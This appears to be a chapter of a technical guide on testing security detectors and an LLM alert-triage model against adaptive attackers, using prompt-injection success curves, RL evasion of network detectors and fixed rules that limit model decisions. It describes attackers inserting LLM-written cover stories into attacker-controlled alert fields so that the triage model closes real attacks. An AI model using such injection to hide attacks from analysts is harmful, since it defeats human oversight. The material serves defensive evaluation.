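A detector with a frozen threshold can still exceed its alert budget. Each test world covered one scored day, and chance alone would explain the two to four days that went over budget. If false alarms arrive independently at an average of ten a day, 42% of days will have more than ten. To keep such days to 5%, a developer would have to aim for an average of about six, or fewer if false alarms come in bursts, and accept lower recall. A vendor could still game the procedure by setting the threshold on unusually quiet days.

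### Counting an attacker's attempts and costs

A success curve gives the share of attacks that succeed within q attempts, for every q up to some limit. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If every attempt had independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, and the first-attempt rate alone is not enough to work out the rest of the curve.

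In Canale's test of Gemini 3.1 flash-lite as a triage model, the attacker's success rate rose from 37% after four attempts to 56% after eight. The rate was still rising when the test ended, so eight attempts were too few to find its limit.

Attempts can also expose the attacker. The model classified the alert as malicious in 85% of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and an 85% chance of prompting an analyst to stop the attack. An attacker who continues until one of these happens succeeds 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.85), or about 6%, of the time. The same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually if the attempts went unnoticed.

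An attacker can sometimes practise on a model other than the target. Canale tested a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model with text that had been written against the two Gemini models. The fine-tuned model closed 5 of 34 attack cases without any added text, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of the old texts for each case. A defender can flatten a success curve by hiding verdicts or limiting queries, but that helps little against an attacker who practises on another model.

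The effort an attack takes can also be measured in time and energy. In the 2026 study *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four attackers to alter botnet traffic until a detector failed to flag it. All four reduced the F1 of three detectors to zero on the altered traffic. The slowest attacker took 15,881 seconds and 1.68 kilowatt-hours on average, and the fastest took 1,048 seconds and 0.11 kilowatt-hours. Someone who tested only the slowest would have overestimated the time and energy needed for an attack by a factor of about fifteen.

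Electricity is a trivial expense for most attackers. Queries, skilled labour and how much a disguise weakens the attack usually matter more. Developers can also inflate a measure of attack difficulty by making one attack algorithm slow to learn while leaving an easier method available. The useful measure is the difficulty of the easiest attack method of any kind that works.

### An adaptive test, step by step

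Canale's test of the complete triage pipeline was small, but its steps are easy to reuse:

1. Run the pipeline on simulated attacks and list the detected attacks that the language model could hide by closing alerts. There were 25.
2. Keep the attacks that have at least one alert containing text the attacker controls, such as a command line. This left eight.
3. Run the model again on the unchanged alerts, and set aside any attack that it now hides without help. This left seven.
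4. Have another language model write a cover story for the attack and insert it into every field the attacker controls.
5. Run the triage model and show the attacker its verdict on one of the altered alerts.
6. Let the attacker revise the story, for up to four rounds in total.
7. Count a success only if every alert about the attack is closed. Alerts that the attacker cannot alter keep their original verdicts.

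In two cases the model closed the alert under attack, but another alert remained each time, so the attacker hid nothing. The third step prevented a false success, because Gemini 4 does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. It kept the eighth attack visible in the original run but hid it in the second, without any cover story. Running each unchanged case several times would measure this variation better. The model calls for the test cost $0.79.

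A test's designers also have to state what the attacker knows. Narisetty and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system's design, including its defences, and can optimise against them, but cannot alter the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules. For an intrusion detector, the threat model should also include the other routes into the network that the attacker may try.

### Why a stronger attacker may exist

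The lowest recall found in an adaptive test is only an upper bound on the detector's robustness, because a stronger attacker might reduce recall further.

Narisetty and colleagues' own test of Progent, a defence that checks each action of an AI agent against fixed rules, illustrates the problem. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The 2.6% is better evidence that the adaptive attack was weak than that Progent is strong. An attacker who can adapt can also reuse the fixed attacks, so the best attack on Progent succeeds at least 4.2% of the time, apart from chance variation.

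They leave a stronger, optimised attack for later work and say their result does not establish that fixed rules are harder to beat. This caution is reasonable because they also report that another team broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the twelve had originally reported near-zero attack success.

Testers can check an attacker's strength by including the best fixed attacks in its repertoire, or by running it against a detector with a known hole to see whether it finds the hole. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that attacker's success rate more precise. If an attacker fails in all of 300 independent attacks, its true success rate is probably below 1%, but another attacker's rate could be far higher. A guarantee requires an argument that covers every attack in the threat model, such as one based on a rule that forbids a model from closing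 certain alerts.

### Stopping rules and cautious rewards

In the experiments with language models, researchers could find where the true score peaked only by using a gold model. A detector's recall on held-out attack types can serve as a rough substitute for the gold score. After each stage of training, developers measure recall on the validation types within the alert budget and keep the version with the highest recall.

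In Canale's triage experiments, this rule would have chosen the model with two epochs of supervised training over the one-epoch model and all six GRPO models. Early stopping can therefore mean training longer with one method and not starting another. The chosen model's result would slightly overstate its performance, because picking the best of several versions also selects for luck, so the sealed types are needed to correct for that.

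A reward ensemble deals with errors in a learned reward. Suppose a team trains five reward models to predict how an experienced analyst would grade a triage decision. For closing an alert they predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7, and all five predict 0.25 for sending it to review. The average for closing is 0.54, so a policy trained on the average would close the alert. A pessimistic reward subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, or uses the lowest prediction. With one standard deviation subtracted, closing scores about −0.03 and review still scores 0.25, so the policy would send the alert to review.

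A pessimistic ensemble works only when its reward models disagree where they are wrong. Five models trained on the same alerts may all have missed the same kind of attack. An ensemble would not have fixed the incentive in Canale's reward either, because a fixed table set the points. Pessimism also sends more alerts to analysts, which uses up the alert budget. The stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues is similarly pessimistic, and it also gave up some reward to avoid a fall.

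### Refreshed data and adversarial training

Retraining on recent data corrects for change that has already happened. In the test on Windows files, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The original classifier caught 70% to 96% of this unfamiliar malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. With monthly retraining, overall recall stayed between 96% and 99.5%.

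Costa and colleagues compare two policies for updating a detector built from many small models. Updating on a schedule is simple but often makes the detector lose older patterns. Replacing individual models only when their performance drops preserves more of them. Both policies depend on labels, and unnoticed attacks are either missing from the new training data or labelled benign. Four of NCSA's eleven attacks set off no relevant network alert, so retraining a detector only on its own confirmed alerts would have left those attacks out.

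Adversarial training tries to prepare for changes before they happen. For each attack x, it looks for the allowed change δ that fools the detector most, then adjusts the detector's parameters θ to reduce the resulting error:

minimise over θ: the average over x of max L(θ, x + δ), over all δ in the threat model

L is the training loss, which is high when the detector is wrong. Finding its true maximum is usually impractical, so developers use whatever changes an attack algorithm can find. Training has the same limit as testing, because nobody knows what a stronger attacker would have found.

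### Training a detector and its attackers in turn

Ioannou and colleagues turned adversarial training into a repeated contest. They used 2.7 million network flows, about 124,000 of them from a botnet whose traffic had already been altered to evade detection. The attacker could make up to ten attempts per flow and received the detector's estimated probability of an attack after each one. Its reward rose as that probability fell, dropped slightly for large changes and increased by 5 points if it evaded the detector. An optional anomaly detector screened the flows and penalised the attacker for conspicuous changes.

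The defender then collected successful evasions and retrained the detector on them, the original data and extra benign traffic. The retrained detector replaced the old one only if its F1 improved in validation and its false-positive rate stayed within a limit. The validation included a separate set of adversarial flows.

For one neural network, they ran the whole cycle twice:

| Detector | F1 on the original test | F1 against an attacker trained on this version |
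|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.0000 | below 0.01 |
| After the first cycle | 0.9998 | 0.31 |
| After the second cycle | 0.9998 | not reported |

Ioannou and colleagues say retraining restored performance to near-perfect levels, but they are describing the middle column, which was measured on untouched test data, not fresh attacks. The original detector scored 1.0000 on the same data while the attacker evaded it almost every time, so this score cannot measure recovery.

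If false alarms were as rare as in the first round, the score of 0.31 corresponds to a recall of about 18%, so a new attacker still got more than four fifths of its flows through. After the first cycle, the attacker needed 2.4 times as many training episodes to reach the same evasion rate, but the detector was still easy to evade.

The evidence on forgetting is mixed. In the two-cycle experiment, F1 on the original data barely changed and the false-positive rate did not measurably rise. But when the strongest attacker faced either of two weak anomaly detectors, average F1 after retraining was 0.20 lower than without one. Ioannou and colleagues attribute this to the anomaly detectors flagging only about 60% of the altered flows, which left too few representative evasions for retraining.

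One of the study's five types of detector may have missed every attack. Average accuracy fell by 0.918 percentage points. Attacks made up 4.6% of the test, so average accuracy would have fallen by 0.919 points, and F1 by 0.20, if one type had missed them all and the other four had been unaffected. This is an inference from the averages, but the match is close. If it is right, the promotion rule either was not in force in those runs or did not work as described, because it should have rejected such a detector and kept the old one.

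A detector can also lose the ability to catch evasions that earlier attackers used. Developers can test for this by saving all successful evasions and running each later version of the detector on them.

### Whether one simulated attacker recreates the problem

Training against one simulated attacker partly recreates the original problem. Recall against that attacker becomes the new proxy score, and the detector may learn patterns specific to that attacker. In the two-cycle experiment, even a fresh attacker using the same learning algorithm defeated the retrained detector. It switched to smaller changes and more queries, which were harder for the anomaly detector to flag.

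Developers can hold some attackers out of training, as they do with attack types. For example, they could train a detector against two of the four algorithms and test it against the other two. This would be a better test, but all four algorithms alter the same 39 features, and none has to produce traffic that could exist on a real network. A detector that withstood all four might still miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. It therefore matters more to vary how attackers reach their goal than to vary which algorithm disguises a single method.

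The promotion rule can be over-optimised too. If a developer compares many candidates on the same validation data, some will pass by luck. The Ladder's remedy for leaderboards would help because it accepts a new version only if it beats the old one by a fixed margin.

### Limits on what the model may decide

Developers can also accept that a model will make mistakes and limit what those mistakes can do. Canale's complete pipeline applies three fixed rules:

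- A severe signal from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day goes straight to an analyst.
- An alert with a combined risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to an analyst, without a call to the model.
- The model may close any other alert only if it calls the alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

The detection stage found 127 of the 209 attacks in three test worlds. The first two rules sent 102 of these (80%) to analysts regardless of the model's output. The pipeline's recall in these worlds would therefore have been 0.49 even if the model had closed everything it could, compared with 0.61 if it had closed no attacks.

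In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 attacks left to it. It closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but every attack kept at least one other alert. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. With the same model answers but without the three rules, the pipeline would have lost four attacks and had 3.3 false alarms a day. The rules therefore kept the pipeline from losing four attacks but added 2.5 false alarms a day. On three fresh worlds, Gemini 4 hid four of 23 attacks.

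The limits mattered more with weaker models. A small model trained for one supervised epoch hid 15 of the 25 attacks, and a version with GRPO hid four. A model trained for two epochs hid none but left 10.2 false alarms a day. All three gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the third rule's confidence requirement never stopped them. Canale suggests that the system should refuse to close an alert whose signals never appeared in the model's training data, but has not tested this.

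Such rules protect only what the detection stage finds. The pipeline's recall was 0.17 on attack types written after tuning. Gemini 4 hid none of the 14 attacks that reached it, so the misses came from the detection stage. The model's input also affected recall on familiar attacks. In one test world, recall with the same model was 0.37 when its input came from a simple method of combining signals and 0.67 when it came from the tuned graph method, with the same number of false alarms. An attacker who learns the rules can also try to keep every alert's risk below 0.9, so that cut-off needs its own test against adaptive attackers.

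### An evaluation plan for one detector

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its current detector. It has a year of labelled traffic, can stage 24 types of attack and has analysts who can examine ten false alarms a day. The plan could go as follows:

1. Write down the threat model and the decision rule before training. The attacker has one employee's password, may use any staged route and can practise on a purchased copy of the product. The new detector must match the current one on sealed attack types and in the adaptive test, and may exceed ten false alarms on at most 5% of days.
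2. Assign 14 attack types to training and four to validation. A separate team writes the remaining six and keeps them sealed.
3. Train on months one to six. Use recall averaged over the four validation types to decide when to stop and which settings to keep.
4. Set the threshold on months seven and eight, aiming for six false alarms a day, and freeze it. Analysts can identify false alarms within days, so this step doesn't have to wait for full investigations.
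5. Test once on months nine to twelve, with staged attacks of every type in each month. Run a random detector and a simple random forest on the same data to check that the test isn't too easy.
6. Give an adaptive attacker 20 attempts at each of 60 attacks. Include the best fixed attacks and at least one method that nobody used in training.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

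| Measure | Current detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on a public benchmark | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Recall on familiar types, month 9 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Recall on familiar types, month 12 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Recall on sealed types | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Days with more than ten false alarms, out of 122 | 5 | 6 |
| Attacks that get through within one attempt | 12% | 8% |
| Attacks that get through within 20 attempts | 35% | 52% |

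The new detector performs better on the benchmark, on familiar attacks and against an attacker with one attempt, and it meets the limit on false alarms. But it fails the other two conditions, and its lead on familiar attacks shrinks from 12 points to 5 in three months.

The evidence from the sealed types is weak by itself. Suppose the new detector did worse on five of the six. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that lopsided, in one direction or the other, about 22% of the time. The adaptive test also favours the current detector, so the company keeps it. A company that mainly faces indiscriminate attacks could reasonably prefer the new detector, but it should write that preference into the decision rule at the start.

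The developers have now seen the results on the six sealed types, so those types go into the training set, and the separate team writes six new ones before the next comparison.
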